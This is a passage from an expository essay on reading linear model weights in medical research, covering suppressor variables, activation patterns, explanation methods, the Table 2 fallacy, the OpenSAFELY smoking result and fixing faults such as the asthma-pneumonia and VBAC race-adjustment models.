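Since x₁ − x₂ = signal, the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor doesn't record the brain signal at all, yet its weight is as large as the first sensor's. Two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the sensors records the signal.

Doctors make the same kind of correction when they subtract a patient's usual creatinine from today's value to see whether the kidneys have worsened. In a model with both values as features, the usual value would get a negative weight, even if it were the same on average in patients with and without new kidney damage.

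### Age as a correction for blood pressure

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to use the patient's age to identify a high reading.

Some invented numbers show how misleading the weight on age can be. Suppose healthy people have an average systolic pressure of 100 plus half their age, the disease adds 20 mmHg, and people of the same age and health vary with a standard deviation of 10. Half of the patients have the disease at every age, and ages average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. The correct logistic regression is then

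log-odds of disease = −22 + 0.2 × (blood pressure) − 0.1 × (age)

A reading of 140 means an 88% risk of the disease at age 40, when the healthy average is 120, but a 12% risk at age 80, when the healthy average is 140. The odds ratio for age is therefore e^(−1) = 0.37 per decade. In a results table, this ratio makes the disease look more common in younger people, although it is equally common at 40 and 80.

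Removing age from the model because it is unrelated to the disease would increase the share of wrong classifications from 16% to 24%. Without age, the best cut-off is a pressure of 140, so the model would classify half of the healthy 80-year-olds as ill and miss half of the ill 40-year-olds. With age included, the average score is the same at every age.

This can also happen with sex or race. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, used to predict a disease that affects both equally. A weight on sex in this model is not evidence of bias, and removing it would introduce bias.

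### Twice the weight and no information

In the scalp example, the two weights were equally large. Haufe and colleagues also constructed a case in which the useless feature gets the larger weight. A classifier uses two brain measurements, x₁ and x₂, to tell which of two movements a person is imagining. On average, x₁ is +1.5 for one movement and −1.5 for the other, while x₂ is 0 for both. For each movement, the variances are 1.02 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂, and their covariance is −0.30.

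Both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, so the best classifier is linear discriminant analysis, a linear model with the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the lists of averages in the two groups, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The difference between the averages is (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so the weights are

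w₁ = 3 × 0.15 / 0.063 = 7.1

w₂ = 3 × 0.30 / 0.063 = 14.3

Only their ratio matters for the classification, so they can be written as (1, 2).

The classifier uses x₂ to cancel some of the noise in x₁. When x₁ is too high by chance, x₂ is usually low, so adding 2x₂ brings the score back down. The variance within each group falls from 1.02 for x₁ alone to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 for the score, while the gap between the group means stays at 3. The classifier is wrong about 1% of the time, compared to 7% with x₁ alone. In the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew, the correlation with the true class was 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the score.

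The factor of two is partly due to the units, since x₂ varies much less than x₁. Dividing both features by their within-group standard deviations changes the weights to 1 and 0.77. On this scale, a pure suppressor can't have a larger weight in magnitude than the informative feature when there are only two features, but it can when there are more. Suppose ten blood markers all contain the same signal and the same age-related baseline, plus independent errors, and an eleventh feature contains only the baseline. The best model averages the ten markers and subtracts the baseline, so each marker gets a weight of 0.1 and the suppressor gets −1.

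### From weights to an activation pattern

The weights specify how to calculate the signal from the measurements. Finding where the signal appears requires a description of how each measurement changes with the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a backward model and this description a forward model, and show how to get from one to the other.

Let s = w·x be the model's score, with the average of every feature set to zero. The forward model is

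x = a·s + ε

where a contains one number per feature and ε is whatever part of the features is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with s removes ε and leaves Cov(x, s) = a × Var(s). Because s is a weighted sum of the features, Cov(x, s) is also Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance table for all the data, with both groups together. So

a = Σₓw / Var(s)

The list a is the activation pattern. In the example, pooling the groups raises the variance of x₁ to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27 and leaves the other entries unchanged. With weights of (1, 2), the calculation is

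x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ differs between the classes. The same calculation gives age a pattern value of zero in the blood pressure model.

Patterns are also more stable than weights. In the two hypothetical samples with creatinine and urea, the unpenalized weights of both markers changed sign from one sample to the other. Multiplying the weights by the covariances gives values close to 1 for both markers in both samples.

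To test the method with more features, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each. The signal was in the upper left and lower left of a grid, and a much stronger distractor was in the upper left and upper right. They compared several lists of numbers with the true signal pattern:

| Method | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
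| Logistic regression weights, lasso | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression weights, ridge | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns, and covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96–0.99 |

All three kinds of logistic regression put large weights on the upper right, where there was no signal. These weights were so consistent across the datasets that they would have passed a significance test and the resampling checks that analysts use to detect unstable weights. A lasso penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a model that drops the suppressor loses accuracy.

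Real recordings show a similar difference. Haufe and colleagues extracted five brain rhythms from scalp recordings of a person resting in a parked car with their eyes closed. A single source in the brain could explain each activation pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the weights were only 0.27 to 0.56. All five sets of weights were largest over the middle of the head, although three of the rhythms came from the back.

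### What a pattern leaves out

For linear discriminant analysis and ordinary linear regression, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could calculate this covariance without training a model. So the model improves the predictions, but its pattern reveals nothing about the disease that examining each feature separately would not. With a penalty or a logistic loss, the pattern and the covariances are no longer exactly proportional, though they were about equally accurate in the simulation.

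The pattern also can't replace the weights as a description of the model. Age has a pattern value of zero in the blood pressure model, but changing a patient's age from 40 to 80 still lowers the score by 4. A feature with a pattern value of zero can also be important for accuracy, since removing x₂ from the movement classifier makes it wrong seven times as often.

Which list is more useful depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast locating a brain function for surgery with running a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate. A surgeon who followed the weights could cut in the wrong place, whereas the device only needs accurate predictions.

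Patterns are harder to interpret on clinical tables than on brain recordings, where all channels usually have the same unit. Switching creatinine from mg/dL to µmol/L makes its entry in the pattern 88 times larger. Dividing each entry by the feature's standard deviation fixes this, but it also makes noisy features look less relevant, which is why correlation did worse than covariance in the simulation. For a mixture of laboratory values and diagnoses, the division is probably still worthwhile.

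If a model's score still contains a lot of noise, its pattern will also include features that measure the noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

### Testing explanation methods on suppressors

Some post-hoc explanations can also mislead, even for a linear model. For their benchmark, Wilming and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 100 simulated datasets like those above. They used the AUROC to measure how well common explanation methods ranked the pixels with signal above the rest. Even when the models classified almost perfectly, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1.

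Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out exactly what many of these methods do with one informative feature and one suppressor. The blood pressure model and the movement classifier can illustrate some of their results:

- The standard form of SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For an 80-year-old, age contributes −0.1 × 20 = −2 to the log-odds, as if being old protected against the disease.
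- LIME fits a linear model near the patient. When the original model is already linear, this roughly reproduces its weights.
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature between patients and measures the damage. Shuffling x₂ in the movement classifier raises its error rate from 1% to 12%, which is worse than leaving x₂ out altogether.
- A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. For a 40-year-old with a pressure of 140, the shortest route to a risk of 50% is to lower the pressure by 8 mmHg and become four years older.

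Only methods that accounted for the correlations between the features gave the suppressor a value of exactly zero. However, one such method, a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, still gave it a non-zero value.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace such results to how the data arise. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85 plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. With their numbers, a logistic regression would have a weight of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrate. At a glucose of 130, the risk of diabetes is 99% after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate and less than 0.1% after one with 100. The risk is lower because the larger breakfast could explain the high glucose, not because it prevents diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP,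 are negative for carbohydrate. Martin and Haufe's version gives carbohydrate no importance, but this method requires a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone can't supply.

### Attempts to repair the explanations

Suppressors only work through correlation, so one possible repair is to remove the correlations before training, which is known as whitening. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) combined five such transformations with 16 explanation methods on small images of geometric shapes. Averaged over all methods, three of the transformations nearly restored the accuracy that the explanations had on images with uncorrelated backgrounds. But the improvement varied a lot between explanation methods and models.

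Whitening also changes the features themselves. Standardising the movement classifier's two features and then whitening them symmetrically reduces the suppressor's weight from 43% to 23% of the other feature's weight. Some weight remains because the whitened x₂ contains a little of x₁, which makes it related to the class. This may be harder for a doctor to interpret than the original problem, because a feature like "age with some blood pressure mixed in" isn't something doctors measure.

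*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to neural networks. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does, and then calculates how each feature varies with that model's score among similar cases in the training data. On the shape images, it generally highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than other explanation methods. But when the shapes could appear anywhere on a correlated background, edge-detection filters, which don't use the model, did as well or better. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases similar to the one it explains, which could be a problem for patients with unusual records.

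Judging features one at a time has a different weakness, which Martin and Haufe point out. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and half of the population has each variant, independently of the other. Either variant alone is then unrelated to the disease, although together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe's own example multiplies two coin flips. It works if the flips count as −1 and 1, but not with the 0 and 1 that they specify, because a 1 on either flip then raises the chance of the outcome from 0 to 50%.)

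### What would make an explanation correct

By 2026, Haufe and colleagues had concluded that the underlying problem was a lack of definitions. Developers typically invent an algorithm first and then show that its output looks sensible on some examples, without stating what anyone may conclude from it. Haufe and colleagues propose starting with what users need to know, turning that into a formal problem, designing a method for it, and then testing the method mathematically and on artificial data where the right answer is known.

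Haufe and colleagues' main example of a formal criterion is the statistical association property, which a method has if it assigns importance only to features that are statistically related to the outcome. The weights of a linear model lack this property, as do SHAP and LIME. Haufe and colleagues therefore reject the usual distinction between interpretable models and black boxes with explanations. In their view, nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how the training data came about.

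The criterion is a minimum requirement, and a feature can meet it for uninteresting reasons. For example, a confounded feature meets it because an unobserved cause affects both the feature and the outcome, which makes them related. *Feature salience* (2026) distinguishes confounding from suppression.

The call for definitions is convincing, but this definition doesn't suit every purpose. Haufe and colleagues themselves note that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses, to prune the rest. For that developer, an explanation that left out the suppressor would be wrong.

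### How often suppressors get large weights

All of these tests use data built to contain suppressors, so they can't show how common the problem is. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) tried a more realistic test in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*. They took recordings from electrodes inside the skull of a resting patient with epilepsy, divided them at random into two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in one condition. The noise and its correlations were real, but the researchers knew which channels contained the signal. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels containing it, and trained a linear SVM and a related method that selects whole channels.

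Channels without signal seldom ranked among the top ten, especially when the signal was strong or present in many channels. When the signal was weak, both methods gave some of these channels too much weight. Testing each channel separately also produced errors, in this case false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are sometimes a reliable guide to the signal, but that it is hard to know whether this holds for a given dataset.

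These results are compatible with the earlier simulations. Haufe and colleagues made the distractor six times as large as the signal in the data, whereas Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda added no distractor beyond the patient's own brain activity. The classifier probably matters too. In linear discriminant analysis, the ratio of the weights doesn't depend on signal strength, so the movement classifier would still have weights of (1, 2) if the averages were ±15. An SVM maximizes the margin between the groups, and cancelling noise widens that margin little once the signal alone separates them easily.

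This is only modest reassurance for health data, because the recordings came from one patient and most clinical outcomes are hard to predict. AUROCs for these outcomes are often between 0.7 and 0.85, so they are closer to the weak-signal cases. But perfect suppressors must be rare, since few features in a medical record are completely unrelated to a disease. Wilming and colleagues admit that the practical effect is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data for each application.

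### What a defender of weights can say

A defender of linear models can reply that the weight on age accurately describes the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, defines interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. By that definition, a model with a suppressor is as interpretable as one without. Anyone can calculate what it will predict for an 80-year-old, and every weight shows exactly how its feature affects the model's output.

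Even the associational reading of the weight on age is correct when it is limited to patients with the same blood pressure. Among patients with a blood pressure of 140, 40-year-olds have the disease far more often than 80-year-olds, and the weight describes this difference correctly. It does not show that the disease is more common in the young overall.

Wilming and colleagues accept that a suppressor is related to the outcome once the other feature is known, and that knowing a feature's influence on the model can help in finding faults. But they think such conditional relationships can be of little interest in practice. That may be true for a researcher looking for risk factors, but it is less convincing for a doctor who has just measured a patient's blood pressure and needs the patient's age to interpret it.

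Their argument about how people react to such weights is stronger. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may see its large weight and wrongly decide that the model can't be trusted. Among other things, they suggest showing only features that both influence the model and are related to the outcome by themselves. This would prevent the misunderstanding, but it would also hide a feature that changes the prediction for a given blood pressure from 88% to 12%.

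It seems better to print both numbers. For the blood pressure model, the table would be:

| Feature | Weight in the full model | Weight as the only feature |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, per mmHg | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Age, per year | −0.1 | 0 |

A feature with a clear weight in the full model but none by itself is probably a suppressor. A clear weight by itself but none in the full model suggests a redundant feature, like the urea that lasso dropped because creatinine was already in the model. Both columns need confidence intervals, since with few patients a weak relationship can easily look like none. In real data, the weight for age by itself would rarely be exactly zero. A more common warning sign is a feature whose two weights have opposite signs.

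## Deciding whether a weight can be read as a cause

A feature may be a suppressor if its weight changes sign when other features are added to the model. But the weights before and after may also measure different parts of the feature's causal effect, or include something that isn't its effect. The data alone can't show which explanation is right, because that depends on what causes what. The right set of features to adjust for also differs between causal questions, so a single fitted model generally can't give the causal effect of every feature in it.

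### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, use the example of cancer patients who develop a blood clot in a vein. Doctors consider the size of the tumour when they decide on chemotherapy, and a large tumour also raises the risk of a clot by itself. Chemotherapy raises the risk too, partly by changing the number of platelets in the blood. Here is a simplified version of their diagram, with an undiagnosed bone-marrow disease added. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

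tumour size → chemotherapy → platelet count → clot

tumour size → clot ← chemotherapy

platelet count ← marrow disease → clot

If an analyst wants to estimate the effect of chemotherapy on blood clots, tumour size is a confounder because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. The model has to adjust for it by comparing patients whose tumours are the same size. Chemotherapy affects clotting partly through platelet count, which is therefore a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove that part of the effect from the estimate.

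Platelet count is also a collider, a common effect of two causes, here chemotherapy and marrow disease. Suppose chemotherapy lowers the count and marrow disease raises it. A patient with a high count despite chemotherapy is then more likely to have marrow disease. Comparing patients with equal counts therefore makes chemotherapy look more dangerous than it is, even if the two causes are unrelated among all patients.

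The following example, which uses invented numbers and leaves out platelets and marrow disease, shows how adjustment affects each weight. In it, large tumours and chemotherapy each double the risk of a clot.

| | Clots without chemotherapy | Clots with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with small tumours | 16 of 800 (2%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| 1,000 patients with large tumours | 8 of 200 (4%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |

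Of the 1,000 patients who had chemotherapy, 72 got a clot, compared with 24 of the 1,000 who didn't. This ratio of 3 overstates the effect of chemotherapy, because most patients who had it also had large tumours, which raise the risk of clots too. A model that includes both chemotherapy and tumour size gives chemotherapy the correct ratio of about 2, which is a weight of about 0.7 in a logistic regression.

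The totals for tumour size are the same, with 72 clots among patients with large tumours and 24 among those with small ones. The model with both features again gives a ratio of about 2, but this time the full effect is the unadjusted ratio of 3. A large tumour raises the risk of a clot partly by leading doctors to give chemotherapy, and the weight on tumour size leaves that part out. The same adjustment therefore corrects the weight on chemotherapy but pushes the weight on tumour size below its full effect. This difference can't be seen in the table, because it depends on the fact that tumour size influences treatment.

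### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list the odds ratios for all of a model's features in one table, usually the second, after one that describes the patients. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warned that this layout encourages readers to interpret every row the same way. Their example is a logistic regression that predicts stroke within ten years from HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the risk of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke.

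If nothing is missing from this diagram, all three weights are causal, but they measure different kinds of effect. The weight on HIV gives its total effect. The weight on smoking gives only the part of its effect that doesn't pass through HIV, and the weight on age gives only the part that remains when smoking and HIV are both held constant. Taken literally, the weight on age describes people who grow older while someone keeps their smoking fixed. Westreich and Greenland point out that doing this to smokers would be unethical.

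Suppose a model of stroke includes HIV, smoking and age, and an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. The weight on HIV is still right, because the factor is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. The weight on smoking is confounded. The weight on age is also wrong, because age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking, which makes smoking a collider. The table of weights contains one sound causal estimate and two misleading ones, all with the same kind of confidence interval. More patients would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct the misleading weights.

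*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal research, advises readers not to interpret the weights of confounders at all. Westreich and Greenland are less strict, since such a weight can be useful. For example, a researcher whose data on HIV and stroke don't include smoking could use the direct effect of smoking reported in another study to estimate how much the omission matters. Westreich and Greenland recommend that researchers who report such a weight state which kind of effect it estimates.

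### Smoking and deaths from COVID-19

In a well-known recent case, smoking appeared to protect people from dying of COVID-19. *OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) analysed the primary-care records of 17,278,392 adults in England, of whom 10,926 died with COVID-19 between February and early May 2020.

They used Cox regression, which models the hazard, the rate of death at a given moment. A patient's features multiply a shared baseline hazard by some factor, and the linear score is the logarithm of that factor. Raising e to the power of a weight gives a hazard ratio, so a ratio of 0.89 corresponds to a weight of −0.12. The features add up as they do in logistic regression, so each weight depends on the rest of the model in the same way.

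In the raw counts, 24 per 100,000 current smokers died, compared with 45 per 100,000 people who had never smoked. But people over 80 had more than 20 times the hazard of people in their fifties, and smoking is less common in old age. Adjusting for age and sex reversed the comparison, and adjusting for illnesses reversed it again:

| Features in the model besides smoking | Hazard ratio, current smokers against never-smokers | 95% confidence interval |
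|---|---|---|
| Age, sex | 1.14 | 1.05–1.23 |
| Age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98–1.18 |
| Age, sex, chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 | 0.90–1.06 |
| All features except ethnicity | 0.89 | 0.82–0.97 |

Adjusting for age was right for a causal question, because smoking can't change anyone's age. But smoking causes much chronic respiratory disease. A model that includes this disease compares smokers with never-smokers who have the same recorded lung disease, so its weight for smoking leaves out the deaths that smoking causes by damaging the lungs. The full model also included heart disease, stroke and cancer, which smoking can cause.

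Adjusting for a mediator can shrink a harmful effect to nothing, but that alone would not make smoking look protective. Van Cauwenberg, De Paepe and Poppe (2023) suggest in *Lost without a cause* that respiratory disease is also a collider, because air pollution or a gene could cause both the disease and death from COVID-19.

For example, suppose there are 100,000 smokers and 100,000 never-smokers of the same age. Smoking affects deaths only by causing lung disease, which triples the risk of death. In each group, one person in ten breathes heavily polluted air, which also causes lung disease and separately doubles the risk of death.

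| | Deaths among never-smokers | Deaths among smokers | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 126 of 100,000 | 162 of 100,000 | 1.29 |
| With lung disease | 24 of 5,000 | 78 of 22,000 | 0.74 |
| Without lung disease | 102 of 95,000 | 84 of 78,000 | 1.00 |

Smoking raises deaths by 29% in this population, yet among people with lung disease, smokers die less often than never-smokers. This is because 60% of the never-smokers in this group live in polluted air, compared with 18% of the smokers. A regression that includes smoking and lung disease but omits pollution would give smoking a ratio of about 0.92.

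The published hazard ratios can't show how much of this happened in England. Chance may also have contributed to the result below 1. When Williamson and colleagues added ethnicity to the full model, using only patients whose ethnicity was recorded, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.02, which includes 1.

Williamson and colleagues wrote that the fully adjusted ratio for smoking has no causal interpretation, because the model includes illnesses that probably mediate the effect of smoking. They relied instead on the ratio of 1.07, which they thought did not support a protective effect of nicotine and suggested that any added risk was small. *Risk of death due to COVID-19 among current and former smokers*, a Dutch study, found a similar 8% higher risk for current smokers after adjusting for confounders, which was also not statistically significant.

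Even 1.07 may not be the causal effect of smoking. People who quit because they are ill count as former smokers, which may leave a healthier group of current smokers. In the English data, former smokers had a hazard ratio of 1.43 after adjustment for age and sex.

### How people read the smoking result

The first version of the study, a preprint from May 2020, described "a slight protective effect" in current smokers. Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020), in *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, objected to this wording and quoted a reader on Twitter who had concluded that "Smoking is protective". *What do we actually know about smoking and COVID-19?*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the added features potential confounders. It discussed reasons for a small protective effect but also said that remaining confounding might explain the result.

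Later, The BMJ's *Covid 19*, an investigation of tobacco-industry links, cited the same research as part of the evidence that had disproved any protective effect. It used the 14% higher risk found after adjusting for age and sex, which answers the causal question better than 0.89 does. But adding deprivation and ethnicity to the model lowers the ratio to 1.07, with an interval that includes 1. Van Cauwenberg and colleagues write that causal misreadings led to policies that may have put vulnerable people at risk, but they don't name any.

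In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, Williamson and colleagues agreed with their critics that nobody should interpret the results causally. They said their aim was descriptive, not causal or predictive. They wanted to show who was dying of a new disease so that others could plan causal studies and prediction models.

This is a reasonable aim, but a fully adjusted model isn't an ideal way to describe who is dying. About three quarters of the people who died had high blood pressure or a diagnosis of hypertension, yet the hazard ratio for this condition was also 0.89 in the full model, compared with 1.09 when adjusted only for age and sex. When Williamson and colleagues let the ratio vary with age, it fell from 3.10 in adults under 40 to 0.73 in those over 80. An official deciding whom to protect would learn more from death rates by age and illness than from a single ratio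 that compares people who are alike in some twenty other ways.

### How common the mistake is

In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) checked 180 observational studies published from January 2018 onwards in leading journals in six medical fields. In 14 of the 47 prediction studies (30%), the researchers interpreted their predictors causally. Many of these 14 papers suggested changing modifiable predictors to improve the patient's prognosis. One paper on a dementia risk score described a higher BMI as somewhat protective. The association may also arise because people often lose weight in the years before doctors recognise their dementia.

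The opposite mistake was also common. Of 127 studies about causes, 25 selected confounders by how well they predicted the outcome. In the cancer example, this method could easily add platelet count to the model, because mediators often predict the outcome well.

These figures are rough because one researcher classified most of the studies alone, and the share that mixed up prediction and causation in some way ranged from none of 30 in general medicine to 40% in the worst field. The journals were also prestigious, and Ramspek and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in other journals.

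More recent work suggests the mistake is still widespread. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, list causal wording among the most common errors in papers on "factors associated with" a disease. They cite a review that found the Table 2 fallacy prevalent in oral-health research, but don't give a percentage. Van Cauwenberg and colleagues call the fallacy very common in health promotion and admit that some of their own papers contain it.

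### From a question to a table

The first step in avoiding the fallacy is to write down the question, because questions that sound alike can need different analyses. In *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether the kind of people who have had several severe COVID-19 infections are more likely to have a stroke, and asking whether the infections increase the risk of stroke. Answering the first question requires only comparing people as they are, while the second is about how the same people would have fared with a different history of infection.

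For a causal question, the analyst then draws a causal diagram based on medical knowledge. It should include confounders missing from the dataset, since leaving them out doesn't remove the bias they cause. The model should adjust for a set of features that controls for the confounding, but not for mediators or for colliders that would create new bias. The analyst has to draw the arrows, but software can then find suitable sets of features from the finished diagram.

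Each causal question needs its own model. In Westreich and Greenland's first diagram, estimating the total effect of HIV requires adjusting for smoking and age, estimating the total effect of smoking requires adjusting for age but not HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires adjusting for neither of the others. They suggest that a paper with one main question should print only the result for that exposure and list the other features in a footnote. The analyst can then adjust better for a feature such as age by using a spline, since nobody needs to read its weight.

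Green and Popham (2019), in *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, show how much the diagram matters. They used a survey of 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland, 5.9% of whom rated their health as poor. The odds ratios for poor health were:

| Feature | Alone | With education and occupation | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low education | 2.43 | 1.64 | 1.44 |
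| Manual occupation | 2.79 | 2.33 | 1.99 |
| Low income | 2.48 | – | 1.68 |

Green and Popham assume that education affects occupation and that both affect income. The total effects are then 2.43 for education, 2.33 for occupation and 1.68 for income, each from a different column. Someone who read only the last column would conclude that education mattered least. If income came first and education last, the total effects would instead be 2.48 for income and 1.44 for education. This order is much less plausible, but the regressions and their fit would be identical. (The sample contains only about 74 people in poor health, so the intervals are wide. The one for education alone runs from 1.32 to 4.47.)

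Researchers at workshops run by Van Cauwenberg and colleagues objected that nobody can draw a perfect diagram. The organizers agree, but answer that a published diagram at least lets others see the assumptions and argue with them. A wrong arrow can still lead to a wrong estimate, so it's safest to report the results under every plausible diagram, although more estimates mean more chances for one to look significant by luck.

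A prediction model needs no causal diagram as long as nobody draws causal conclusions from it. One published model for predicting blood clots uses two features, chosen from 20 candidates: the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer. D-dimer is a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun, so it is a sign of a clot rather than a cause.

The table for such a model could carry a label like "These weights are for calculating risk, not for estimating what would happen if a feature changed." For the text, Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo recommend writing that a feature "was associated with a lower probability" of the outcome in the adjusted model, instead of calling it a "protective factor".

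### If clinicians read the weights causally anyway

A sceptic could reply that labels won't help, because doctors need to know what to change and will look for causes in any list of weights. Ramspek and colleagues provide some evidence for this, citing a survey at a blood-transfusion conference in which 60% of 435 attendees accepted a causal interpretation of a prediction model. The COVID-19 preprint shows that even the researchers who build a model can slip into causal language about it.

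One solution is to hide the weights. Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards advised the COVID-19 researchers to improve their table of hazard ratios or remove it. This can work for a research paper, but a hospital that hides a prediction model's weights loses the main advantage of a linear model. Doctors also couldn't spot a dangerous weight, such as one that makes asthma look protective in patients with pneumonia.

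Tennant (2020) used the COVID-19 study as an example in the talk *Table 2 Fallacy* and concluded that nobody can interpret a data-driven prediction model, however transparent it is. This conclusion is too strong unless "interpret" means finding causes, because the mechanical reading of each weight still holds.

Another option is to build models only from features known to be causes. Ramspek and colleagues think that causal features can help a model work in new places and make it more credible to doctors. But this doesn't make the weights safe to read as effects. Smoking is a well-established cause of serious illness, but its hazard ratio was 0.89 because the model also contained some of the illnesses that smoking causes.

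A more ambitious approach is counterfactual prediction, which estimates a patient's risk under each of several possible treatments. A doctor who reads a weight as a cause often wants to know these risks. But counterfactual prediction requires causal methods from the start, and Ramspek and colleagues came across no studies that used it in their review.

For most existing models, it is more practical to take causal information from other sources and print it beside the weights. In the clot example, the model can identify patients at high risk, while trials of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, show what treatment would do for them. The note beside D-dimer could read "sign of a clot, not a target for treatment", and the one beside smoking could read "excludes harm through lung and heart disease". The note beside a missing test could explain that the weight reflects doctors' decisions about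 whom to test. These notes would better inform doctors who are going to think about causes anyway.

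## Using visible weights to find and correct a model's faults

When a doctor sees that a weight is misleading, someone can change the weight as well as add a note beside it. This is the strongest practical argument for readable models. The mechanical reading is enough for this, because an expert only has to see what the model does with a feature to object and ask for a different number. Experts have done this with a pneumonia model and with two widely used equations that included race.

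### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the most accurate models were neural networks. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another.

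The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent them home, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

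Accuracy tests couldn't expose this fault, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better than one that didn't.

The networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature and training again, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found, for example among pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. Its weight on asthma was also negative, but they could easily set it to zero or make it positive.

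Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second dataset, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of features | 0.858 |

The last model again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps because these patients also got earlier and more intensive care. Nobody on the 1990s project had recognised these last two problems. Its logistic regression probably had negative weights on these features too. If so, anyone could have read them, but nobody objected. The asthma problem was easy to spot because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

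Reading every term also gets harder as models grow. For a second model, which predicted hospital readmission from 3,956 features, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. They could therefore have missed a fault elsewhere in the model.

### Race in the caesarean calculator

A calculator from 2007 estimated the chance of a vaginal birth for women who had had a caesarean and were considering labour instead of another operation. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio notes that it asked two yes-or-no questions about race and ethnicity, "African-American?" and "Hispanic?". In the formula its developers published, a yes to the first lowers the log-odds by 0.671 and a yes to the second by 0.680, so each yes roughly halves the odds.

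For a 30-year-old with a BMI of 30 who has never given birth vaginally and whose caesarean was for a reason unlikely to recur, the vaginal birth after caesarean calculator predicts a 69% chance of vaginal birth if she is white and 53% if she is Black or Hispanic. Critics argued that race stands in for the effects of racism on health, and that the formula treated a social category as biology, according to *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Calculator*.

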